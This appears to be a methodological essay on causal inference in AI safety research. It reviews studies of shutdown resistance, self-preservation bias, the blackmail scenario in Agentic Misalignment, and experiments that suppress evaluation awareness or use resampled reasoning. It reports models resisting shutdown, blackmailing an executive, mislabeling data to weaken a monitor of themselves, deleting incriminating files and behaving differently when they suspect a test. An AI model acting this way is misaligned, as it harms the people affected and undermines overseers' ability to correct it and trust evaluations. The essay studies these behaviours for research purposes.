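Besides removing ambiguity, the clarified prompt gave a stronger order and told the model to comply by continuing to request problems. The team added the instruction on how to comply because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently assuming that this was how to accept a shutdown. A model that valued its survival but cared more about following orders would also have complied.

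Suppose, for illustration, that a model resists shutdown when s + t is greater than c, where s and t are the weights it gives to staying in operation and finishing the task, and c is the strength of the instruction to allow shutdown. Let c be 1 under the original prompt and 4 under the clarified one. If the model has already finished the task, t is 0.

| Imagined model | Original prompt | Clarified prompt | Task already finished |
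|---|---|---|---|
| A: s = 0, t = 3 | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| B: s = 2, t = 1 | Resists | Complies | Resists |
| C: s = 0.5, t = 2.5 | Resists | Complies | Complies |

The clarified prompt has the same effect on all three. Waiting until the task is finished rules out B, and this is the DeepMind team's best evidence against a strong survival drive. But A and C still fit, and they differ in whether the model values survival at all. Threatening deletion under the clarified prompt does not help much to distinguish them, because doubling s in model C raises the total only from 3 to 3.5, still below 4. A threat would be more informative with a prompt under which the model resists about half the time.

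Palisade had paired a weaker instruction with a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again". The warning increased resistance in every model they tried, but Palisade cautioned that it was unrealistic and that the models had probably inferred that the situation was fictional. A commenter then rewrote the prompt so that the model earned points for allowing shutdown, added a similar warning, and saw no appreciable increase in resistance. The two results are compatible if the warning's effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

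### What the two sides agree on

A Palisade researcher later wrote that both groups attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never claimed to have found a general survival motive. The groups still disagreed about whether clear instructions are enough to stop the resistance. Palisade's strongest wording had not stopped it in every model, and the DeepMind team found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own, even in the DeepMind environment. "Clear instructions" therefore covers multiple treatments with different effects.

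The Palisade researcher added that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that produces or removes almost any behavior, so readers should know how hard the researchers searched. Palisade had found the resistance on roughly its second attempt. The same concern about unreported choices led economists to use specification curves.

Other commenters argued that task completion and self-preservation are not competing explanations. Theorists have long predicted that an AI system with almost any goal will have a reason to keep operating, because it cannot achieve the goal otherwise. These commenters saw resisting shutdown to finish some math problems as an example of this. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a goal a model takes from its current prompt, which another instruction can override, differs from one it carries across situations. "Self-preservation" can therefore mean valuing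 survival as an end or as a means, and the predictions in the first table apply only to survival as an end.

Thorstad has a different objection, that Palisade studied a single task and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this objection by inserting shutdown requests into recorded work sessions. It tested seven newer models with six requests at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could check the request's digital signature, to remove doubt about who had sent it.

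The models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of tests, depending on the source of the sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, 11.7 percent on a set of command-line tasks. Without the signature check and its accompanying instructions, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5 percent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 percent. Doubt about whether the request to stop was authorized may explain much of the increase, but this was also a bundled change, since it removed a reminder and any mention of a trusted operator. Such doubt cannot explain every failure, because in sessions recorded from real developers, about 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

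The six requests also show why testing one wording is not enough. A warning that the model had nearly used up its token budget ended with an order to terminate, but Kimi K3 sometimes treated it as a deadline and hurried to finish. With the signature check in place, a message that the task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three sources. The task-completion explanation would predict this, because cancellation removes the reason to finish. But that message was also the only one that did not order the model to stop.

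### Varying one feature at a time

A better experiment would vary each feature separately and in combination. The features might include whether shutdown has priority, whether the task is finished, and whether shutdown means a pause or deletion. Two versions of each feature give a factorial design with 2³ = 8 conditions. This design can measure how each feature's effect depends on the others, which a series of single edits to one prompt cannot do.

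In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson found such interactions when they studied why Kimi K2.5 sometimes warned investors about a company's surveillance work for a government agency in Myanmar. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate of warnings from 65 to 35 percent, and also removing several other concerns lowered it to about 3 percent. Changing the country to Sweden did not affect the rate in the original prompt, but lowered it from 18 to 13 percent once other concerns were gone. Aditya and Gerson consider prompt edits their most effective way to test a motive, but caution that it is hard to know what an edit changes.

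In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents take a shortcut because it is useful. The agents could do office and computing tasks by an official route or take a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points. Confusion about the rules cannot explain this drop, because permission stayed the same. When the rules forbade the shortcut, blocking the official route increased its use by 15.7 points, while language about existential stakes reduced it by only 0.5 points. These results favor the explanation that the agents took shortcuts to complete their tasks, at least for the ten models and seven tasks tested.

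Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the rival motives most directly, in *SurvAIval*. They wrote 12 scenarios in which an agent discovers that doing what its user needs will lead to its own deactivation or restriction. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report a fault in its own dose checks. They tested 15 models, relaxing one of eight pressures at a time. The table shows approximate percentages of all runs for four of the changes. The last two columns count runs in which the agent resisted and gave that column's reason.

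| Version | Agent resisted and the needed step failed | Cited its own fate | Cited the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pressures high | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| Agent is restricted, not deleted | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Others can cover its work | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| User puts people's safety first | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| A reviewer will see the log | 20 | 10 | 9 |

Reducing the threat to the agent affected only the cases in which the agent cited its own fate, and arranging cover for its work affected only those in which it cited the task. A single motive would not easily produce this pattern, so different runs probably have different causes. However, the agent's stated reason may not be the real one. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the change from deletion to restriction altered several sentences, so the effect can be attributed only to the edit as a whole.

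### Paraphrases and placebos

If each condition has only one wording, a thousand runs measure the effect of that wording very precisely but may say little about the feature it represents. Suppose the rate of resistance varies across equally good paraphrases with a standard deviation of τ, and the outcome of a single run has a standard deviation of σ. With P paraphrases and R runs of each, the standard error of the average rate is

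√(τ²/P + σ²/(PR)).

If τ is 0.10 and σ is 0.5, running one wording 1,000 times gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Running twenty wordings 50 times each takes the same number of runs and reduces the standard error to 2.7 points.

A placebo edit has the same length, position and emphasis as the real edit but leaves out the information under study. If the real edit says that shutdown takes priority, the placebo could say just as forcefully that a shutdown message may appear and that the model should read it carefully. Subtracting the placebo's effect removes the effects of emphasis and of mentioning shutdown. It does not separate the effect of a clear instruction from that of a forceful one. To do that, the researcher could compare a polite statement that shutdown comes first with an emphatic order that leaves the priority unclear.

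Without such comparisons, a clarifying edit can remove a model's motive along with its confusion. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied a test in which a file said that models scoring above 50 percent in arithmetic would not be deployed and would undergo "unlearning". DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100 percent, scored 50 or below in about 60 percent of runs. Its reasoning suggested it thought the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya removed a misleading phrase, lengthened the file and marked the section on consequences as something models should ignore. The rate of low scores fell to 6.5 percent, and they concluded that confusion fully explained the behavior. But a model that had been protecting itself might also have stopped scoring low after reading that it should ignore the threat.

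A second version moved the consequences to a change log and noted that they still applied, which lowered the rate to 4.2 percent. This version is better evidence, though it also made the threat less prominent. In the comments on *Why did my model do that*, a reader disputed that confusion fully explained similar behavior in o3, and one of the investigators conceded that they had worded their conclusion too strongly.

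### When motives predict opposite choices

Researchers can also design a choice in which the motives favor different options. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. A model that judges only by the figures should give the same answer in both roles, while a model that favors itself should reject the replacement in the first role and recommend it in the second.

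Across 1,000 scenarios, most of the 23 models showed this self-serving reversal more than 40 percent of the time. Random choices would produce it 25 percent of the time, but they would produce the opposite reversal just as often, and the models almost never showed that one. Migliarini and colleagues assembled the prompts from 23 role descriptions, 29 presentations of the figures and 55 ways of asking for a decision, so the result does not depend on one phrase.

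They also added single sentences to the prompt for one Qwen model. A generic line about being honest, helpful and harmless, which serves roughly as a placebo, changed the reversal rate from 76.6 to 77.4 percent. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system lowered the rate to 67.9 percent, and telling the model to accept replacement lowered it to 32.1 percent.

Still, a model could reverse its answer because it argues for whichever side it is assigned. Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral role with no side to defend, but testing this explanation also requires a control in which the model speaks for a system other than itself. A low reversal rate is ambiguous too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its answer in only 3.5 percent of scenarios, but in a separate test it often agreed to be replaced by models with weaker results, so it may have been deferring to any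 challenger.

Zhang and colleagues used pairs of scenarios that changed who would be harmed by a decision. In one pair, an agent labeled transcripts for training a lie detector. It mislabeled deceptive transcripts in 21 percent of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7 percent when the detector would monitor another agent or a human employee. Concern for the task would not explain this difference. In another pair, an agent decided which services would survive a budget cut. It improperly protected itself in 51 percent of runs, but it protected an ordinary software tool in 64 percent, so the first figure does not by itself show self-preservation.

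## Do a model's stated reasons and suspicions cause what it does?

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and often state a motive or a belief. A model might write that it must avoid deletion, or that the situation looks like a test, and then act accordingly. The stated reason may have caused the action, or something earlier may have caused both.

### Blackmail in runs that call the situation real

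Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model handles email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and is about to replace the model with another system. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs when the prompt gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's, and in 86 when it faced only replacement. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict, none of the models tested blackmailed him. Anthropic chose the prompts, so these differences are effects of the prompts.

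Anthropic then added a notice telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or real deployment and should first consider which. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation was real 21.4 percent of the time and that it was an evaluation 64.8 percent of the time. It reached no verdict in the remaining 13.8 percent. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 percent of the runs where it called the situation real and in 6.5 percent of those where it called it an evaluation.

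The gap of almost 49 percentage points is not the effect of the statement, because nobody assigned the statement. All 500 runs used the same model and prompt, so they diverged through the random choice of tokens. An early sentence can influence both what the model later writes about the situation and whether it blackmails anyone. Here is an invented example with 200 runs:

| How the reasoning begins | Later says "real" | Later says "test" | Blackmail rate in both groups |
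|---|---|---|---|
| With the threat to the model | 40 | 10 | 60% |
| With the ethics of the situation | 10 | 140 | 0% |

The model blackmails in 24 of the 50 runs where it writes that the situation is real (48 percent), and in 6 of the 150 where it writes that the situation is a test (4 percent). The statement itself does not affect the blackmail rate, which depends only on how the reasoning begins. If the model already plans blackmail, it might also call the situation real to justify that plan. Anthropic cautioned that it could not be sure of any conclusion here, since written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the behavior.

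Anthropic controlled the notice but not the statement, and the published figures put bounds on the notice's effect. The overall blackmail rate with the notice was 16 percent if none of the undecided runs ended in blackmail and 30 percent if all of them did. Even 30 percent is at least 56 points below the rate without the notice. The notice therefore reduced blackmail a lot, but it is a bundled treatment, since it may have worked by making the model suspect a test or simply by making it stop and think.

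### Planting a hint

Researchers can avoid this confounding by introducing a possible cause themselves. In hint experiments, such as those in Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a model answers the same question with and without a hint, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint makes the model choose B more often but the model's reasoning never mentions the professor, the written reasons omit something that influenced the answer.

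This tests whether the stated reasons are complete, but it does not measure any sentence's effect on the answer. A model could mention the hint without the mention affecting its answer. When a model doesn't mention the hint, it is also hard to tell from a single run whether the model left out a real influence. Suppose the model chooses B 20 percent of the time without the hint and 60 percent of the time with it. Up to a third of the hinted runs that end in B might have ended there anyway, and in those runs the hint had no influence for the model to report.

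What a model acknowledges can also depend on where the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when a cue came from the user rather than a tool, they more often said they would follow it. They also said slightly more often that they suspected a test (2.7 percent of runs with user cues against 0.9 percent with tool cues), which might have contributed to the gap. Excluding the runs with stated suspicion did not remove the gap, and for Kimi K2.6 it grew from 0.215 to 0.241. However, excluding runs because of what the model wrote again compares groups that nobody assigned, and the paper acknowledges that selection could have affected the result.

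### Editing the reasoning by hand

Researchers can test whether a sentence affects a model's behavior by inserting it into the model's reasoning or deleting it. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* used this method on Qwen3-32B, which sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of statement. Like the blackmail figures, this difference is a correlation and doesn't show that the statements changed compliance. The researchers therefore inserted prewritten text into runs that had no such statement, and 10 of 11 insertions changed compliance in the predicted direction.

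Editing a model's reasoning by hand clearly identifies the effect of that edit, but it may not show how the same thought affects the model when the model produces it unaided. A prewritten sentence may fit the surrounding text badly, and the model may ignore it or reverse it a few lines later. If an idea is deleted, the model can write it again.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Resampling keeps the reasoning up to a chosen point and has the model write the rest again. Since the earlier text is identical in every new run, it cannot explain why some runs end differently from others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed the method on math problems, where researchers had previously measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer.

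Forced answers can overstate a sentence's importance. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. Suppose the model always notices this eventually. The forced answer changes from 20 just before the sentence where it notices to 19 just after, so that sentence appears decisive. Resampling shows that deleting the sentence makes no difference, because the model makes the correction later. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, calculations mattered most when measured by forced answers, while plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered most when measured by resampling.

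Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied resampling to a version of the blackmail scenario. They used four open reasoning models and, for each, 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail. For every sentence in a trace, they followed these steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations whose first sentence has a different meaning from the original, as measured by the similarity of their embeddings.
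3. Have another model sort the final responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
4. Compare these responses with those from runs that keep the original sentence.

If pₖ is the share of responses of type k without the sentence and qₖ is the share with it, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ),

which is zero when the two sets of shares are the same.

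A deleted idea can return, so Macar and colleagues searched each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted sentence. If it was close enough, they cut the text there and resampled, repeating this until the idea no longer reappeared. The number of rounds is the idea's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only runs in which the idea never reappeared.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points if blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and each occurred about half the time. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. Before the researchers accounted for ideas that returned after removal, all the categories had looked about equally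 important.

Keeping only runs in which an idea never returns can reintroduce some of the original confounding. Suppose that after a deletion, half the runs lead to a polite farewell and half to a threat, and only the threatening runs mention survival again. Discarding the runs that mention survival would leave only polite farewells, even if the deleted sentence had no effect. Resampling at the point where the idea returns is safer because it holds the earlier text fixed, but the final measure still selects runs by what comes later. This bias would usually exaggerate a sentence's importance, so it casts more doubt on the large effects of plans than on the tiny effects of self-preservation statements.

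### Hand-written against resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from another run of the same model. For the resampled version, they had the model generate candidates at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. The table shows how the text continued immediately after each insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

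| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the immediate differences were modest, but the differences in final outcomes were much larger. The first three kinds of insertion had effects close to zero on average, while resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing. After a handwritten sentence, the model often changed direction briefly, then apparently returned to its earlier course. Sentences that the same model had written in other runs also had little effect, so a familiar style was not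 enough to prevent this.

Resampled sentences may still differ from handwritten ones in content. A sentence that the model generates in context can refer to a particular email or person, while "But I'm not sure" could appear anywhere. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of naturalness from that of specificity. Resampling also works only where the model sometimes produces the desired kind of sentence, so its results apply only to those points. Inserting statements of self-preservation had almost no effect with either method.

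Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations for each sentence would require more than 14,000 runs for a trace of that length. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues propose a method that needs less compute. It estimates how much each part of a trace affects the probability of the later text, and the number of model passes is proportional to the number of parts.

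### When the cause comes before the text

Self-preservation may have influenced the model's behavior even though statements about it have little effect. The model reads about its replacement before it starts writing, and every resampled run starts from the same prompt. If reading the prompt produces a motive, that motive is present in every run. Suppose the motive raises the blackmail rate from 0 to 80 percent whether or not the model mentions survival. Deleting every mention would then leave the rate at 80 percent. Resampling would correctly find that the sentences have no effect, but it would not measure the effect of the motive.

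Changing the prompt, as Anthropic did in its experiment, can measure the total effect of the threat but can't show whether the threat works through self-preservation. Macar and colleagues measured only the part of the effect that passes through a particular kind of sentence. A large total effect is therefore compatible with a negligible effect of those sentences, although the two studies shared only some models and used somewhat different prompts.

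Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive. They still consider it informative, because a model working through a complex situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them later. This is a good argument for plans, which take several steps to work out, but a weaker one for a simple motive, because the model can use the prompt again at every token without first writing "I want to survive".

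Macar and colleagues also studied how a hint that the reasoning never mentions can affect the answer. They selected 40 multiple-choice questions on which the hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, moved its first i sentences to a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the trace 100 times. This is the text equivalent of denoising, with the reasoning as the mediator. The wrong answer usually became more common gradually as i increased. They concluded that the hint nudges many small decisions along the way.

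The transplanted traces had already reached the wrong answer, however, so their sentences would probably favor it even if no hint had been given. A control would transplant traces that reached the same answer without a hint. The researchers have better evidence that the hint changed the reasoning itself. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30 percent less often in hinted runs. Because the researchers assigned the hint, this comparison identifies its effect on the text.

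Their study of hiring has a similar gap. They gave Qwen3-8B the same résumés under names associated with different ethnicities and genders. On average, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5 percent of the difference in its decisions between Black female and White male candidates. The effect of the name is identified because the researchers assigned the names. But the 77.5 percent comes from a regression, and it is a causal share only if nothing else influenced both the sentences and the decisions.

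### Suppressing suspicion of a test

A model can also suspect a test before it writes anything. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, it will look safer to developers than it is. Counting written suspicions can mislead them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5 percent against 12.5 percent), but it mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3 percent against 11.0 percent).

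Developers have therefore tried to reduce suspicion by changing a model's activations. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment with 14 directions that might represent suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic obtained the other four by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. During a run, the researchers subtracted a multiple of one direction v from the activation h at every token, replacing h with h − cv, where c sets the strength.

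They measured the effects on scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct, and on two other tests.

| Test | Runs that voiced suspicion, no suppression | Misconduct, no suppression | Misconduct with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
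| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the temptation scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced written suspicion. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. This reduced suspicion less and never led to misconduct, so the misconduct was probably not a general effect of disturbing the model.

With only ten controls, a direction that does better than all of them has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, by the permutation formula used above for randomized networks. Several of the chosen directions produced misconduct, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but a direction with one or two cases in 100 scenarios is hard to distinguish from one with none. The controls also did not match the strength of the four directions from contrasting prompts. The researchers tuned the strength to produce visible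 effects without making the output incoherent, then excluded any garbled transcripts that remained.

### Is the suppression a valid instrument?

As with patching, we can treat the suppression as an instrument, suspicion as the treatment and misconduct as the outcome. Suppose suppression lowers the share of suspicious runs from 80 to 30 percent and raises misconduct from 0 to 8 percent. If suppression affects misconduct only through suspicion, removing suspicion causes misconduct in 8/50, or 16 percent, of the runs that suppression made unsuspicious. If half the increase comes from something else that suppression changed, the correct figure is 8 percent.

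Written suspicion fell for every direction, which makes the first stage look strong, but a direction might stop the model from writing about tests without stopping it from recognizing them. Anthropic itself suggests that some features may relate more to recognition and others to what the model writes. The kind of suspicion also matters, since Qwen3-32B's behavior depended on whether it thought the user was testing its abilities or its boundaries. Total suspicion could therefore fall while the kind that affects safety stays the same.

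Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, show that pushing a model along a direction can change its written suspicion even if the direction barely predicts that suspicion in ordinary runs. They constructed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts about talking to a user or an evaluator. At its best layer, the direction distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance in all six models they studied. But its correlation with written suspicion across prompts never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, about what random directions gave. Pushing four of the models toward the test end of the direction still raised average suspicion by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Despite this effect, the correlations give little reason to think that the direction ordinarily determines when these models mention a test.

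Anthropic also examined 1,000 ordinary runs of an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, the features' activity weakly predicted misconduct. This supports the idea that the features play a role in the model's ordinary behavior, but Anthropic stresses that they explain little of the variation.

Exclusion is harder to defend. A direction could combine suspicion with a concern for ethics, so suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because its contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behavior and its features do not appear to encode ethics, but it cannot rule this out. Comparing against random directions does not rule it out either, because a random direction is unlikely to contain much of the model's concern for ethics. The comparison can detect damage that any disturbance of that size would cause, but not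 a side effect specific to the directions Anthropic chose.

In one run, suppression led the model to delete incriminating files that it had refused to delete in the original run, where it had not voiced any suspicion. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence of unspoken suspicion. It notes, however, that the altered model did not discuss the deletion at all, so the suppression may have degraded its reasoning or made it carry out every available action without considering the ethics.

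Economists with several instruments for the same treatment can check whether they all imply the same effect. If the directions affected misconduct only through suspicion, and suspicion had the same effect in all affected runs, directions that reduced suspicion equally should increase misconduct equally. Anthropic found that some directions caused much more misconduct than others and that the relationship between suspicion and misconduct was inconsistent. That could mean the directions have side effects, remove different kinds of suspicion or affect different runs.

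Another check is to use suppression where the model has little suspicion to remove. Any resulting misconduct would probably come from some other effect of suppression. The financial crimes test comes close to this, because the model voiced suspicion in only 10 percent of runs, and suppression caused no misconduct. This is mild evidence against such side effects, although the model may have had unspoken suspicions or behaved more reliably on that test.

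Evidence from another model is less reassuring. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested four kinds of contrasting prompts from Claude system cards on Kimi K2.5. Only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmful behavior along with suspicion. A new direction could raise or lower suspicion, but it reduced harm at every strength. If suspicion improves behavior and the direction acts only through suspicion, lowering suspicion should have increased harm. Either written suspicion did not improve behavior in this model, or the direction also reduced harm in some other way.

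### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppression increased misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Suppression had similarly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to follow harmful instructions in longer conversations. This could happen because the model no longer suspects a test, or because the suppressed directions also help it recognize harmful requests.

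In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that written suspicion was significantly higher than in earlier models but had shown "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic instead had an investigator examine each transcript with interpretability tools and a judge score how far the model's awareness of a test had influenced its behavior. The score was 6 or higher out of 10 in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card contains little or nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

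The objection is sound for this score. A score of 6 means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That is a causal claim, but the judge bases it on a single run, which does not show what the model would have done without that awareness.

### Models trained to react to a test

Researchers can examine these methods more directly by training a model to behave in a known way when it recognizes a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looks like a test. They resampled the reasoning until a detector found no mention of a test. A version of Nemotron still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often on test-like tasks, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often. The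 behavior can therefore persist when the reasoning doesn't mention a test, so removing such a mention and seeing no change would not show that recognizing the test was irrelevant.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without writing about the test. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models with this habit, then on reasoning with mentions of testing removed. Researchers can compare the symbol's appearance with the internal evidence. The table shows how often the symbol appeared when the prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, when the researchers also pushed its activations toward deployment, and when they instead told it that this was not an evaluation.

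| Questions | No change | Activations pushed toward deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The strength of the first stage varied greatly across prompts. Steering nearly eliminated the symbol on harmful requests and real conversations, where it was already uncommon, but left it in nine out of ten answers on MMLU. If steering on MMLU did not change some other behavior, a researcher could not conclude that the behavior was independent of suspicion, because most of the suspicion apparently remained. Telling the model that it was not under evaluation worked much better, though that statement could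 also affect other behaviors directly.

It was also difficult to read the suspicion without changing it. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with three families of methods, all built on the original model. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance. Montoya and colleagues used probes on their own models and reached 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5.

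The symbol is an imperfect guide to what the model recognizes. It tracked the cues that make a prompt look like an exam question, but not the suspicions about a user's intentions that the original model voiced on safety tests. On a set of scenarios based on *Agentic Misalignment*, it appeared in only 0.4 percent of runs, even when the model was told outright that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the scenarios' format, which was very different from that of the training examples. Their model therefore provides a known answer for exam-like questions, but not for situations like the one in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle Johnson.

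## What should a paper report before it makes a reliance claim?

A reliance claim combines a measured effect with assumptions about what the effect means. Readers cannot assess those assumptions unless the paper states them, so Lin and Liu propose that every interpretability paper with a causal claim should state its assumptions, as economists usually do. They do not ask researchers to adopt instruments or any other method from economics.

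### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu distinguish validating a description from identifying a cause. A validation metric, such as faithfulness or the size of an ablation effect, measures what changed when the researcher intervened. An identification argument gives reasons to treat that change as evidence for the proposed mechanism rather than another. They think many papers report a good score instead of making this argument.

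A patch may have a large effect through a normally dormant pathway. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature may work even though another autoencoder would divide the same activations differently. Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu ask for five disclosures:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
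2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test it could fail, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

In the first audit, one person coded ten prominent papers. Two made explicit causal claims in the abstract without naming an identification strategy, and the other eight made them only implicitly. Six papers partly discussed their assumptions, and four didn't discuss them at all. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three more partly did so. The remaining two kept validation separate from identification, and both were mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

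Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. Some of the codes are also debatable. For example, the coder recorded no falsifiability test in Wang and colleagues' paper on the name circuit, but the paper's completeness tests come close to being one. Wang and colleagues used them to look for alternatives outside the circuit and found some, though they could have stated more clearly what this result meant for their claim.

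The larger audit provides limited evidence because its two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Neither found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers, but such a section would normally be in the body of a paper. The coders agreed in 57 percent of cases on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of only 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but abstracts may contain too little information to judge. The researchers counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a validation metric for an argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

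### Stating what remains possible

Joshi and colleagues ask papers to report the estimand, the class of interventions the claim covers, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. The equivalence class is a useful addition to Lin and Liu's list, because a paper can state every assumption without listing the rival explanations that still fit the evidence. Lin and Liu put more emphasis on what would happen if an assumption failed, so the two proposals complement each other.

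Joshi and colleagues also studied how papers word their claims. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 papers by their level in Pearl's hierarchy, with some human checking. In 53.5 percent, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports. The figure was 47 percent when they stopped counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and 41.9 percent when the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt. They stress that this measures the wording of claims, not the reliability of the findings.

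Their instructions for classifying claims put "encodes" at the highest level, but their checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A verb alone is therefore a poor guide to what a paper claims, which is a good reason to state the estimand.

### A worked report

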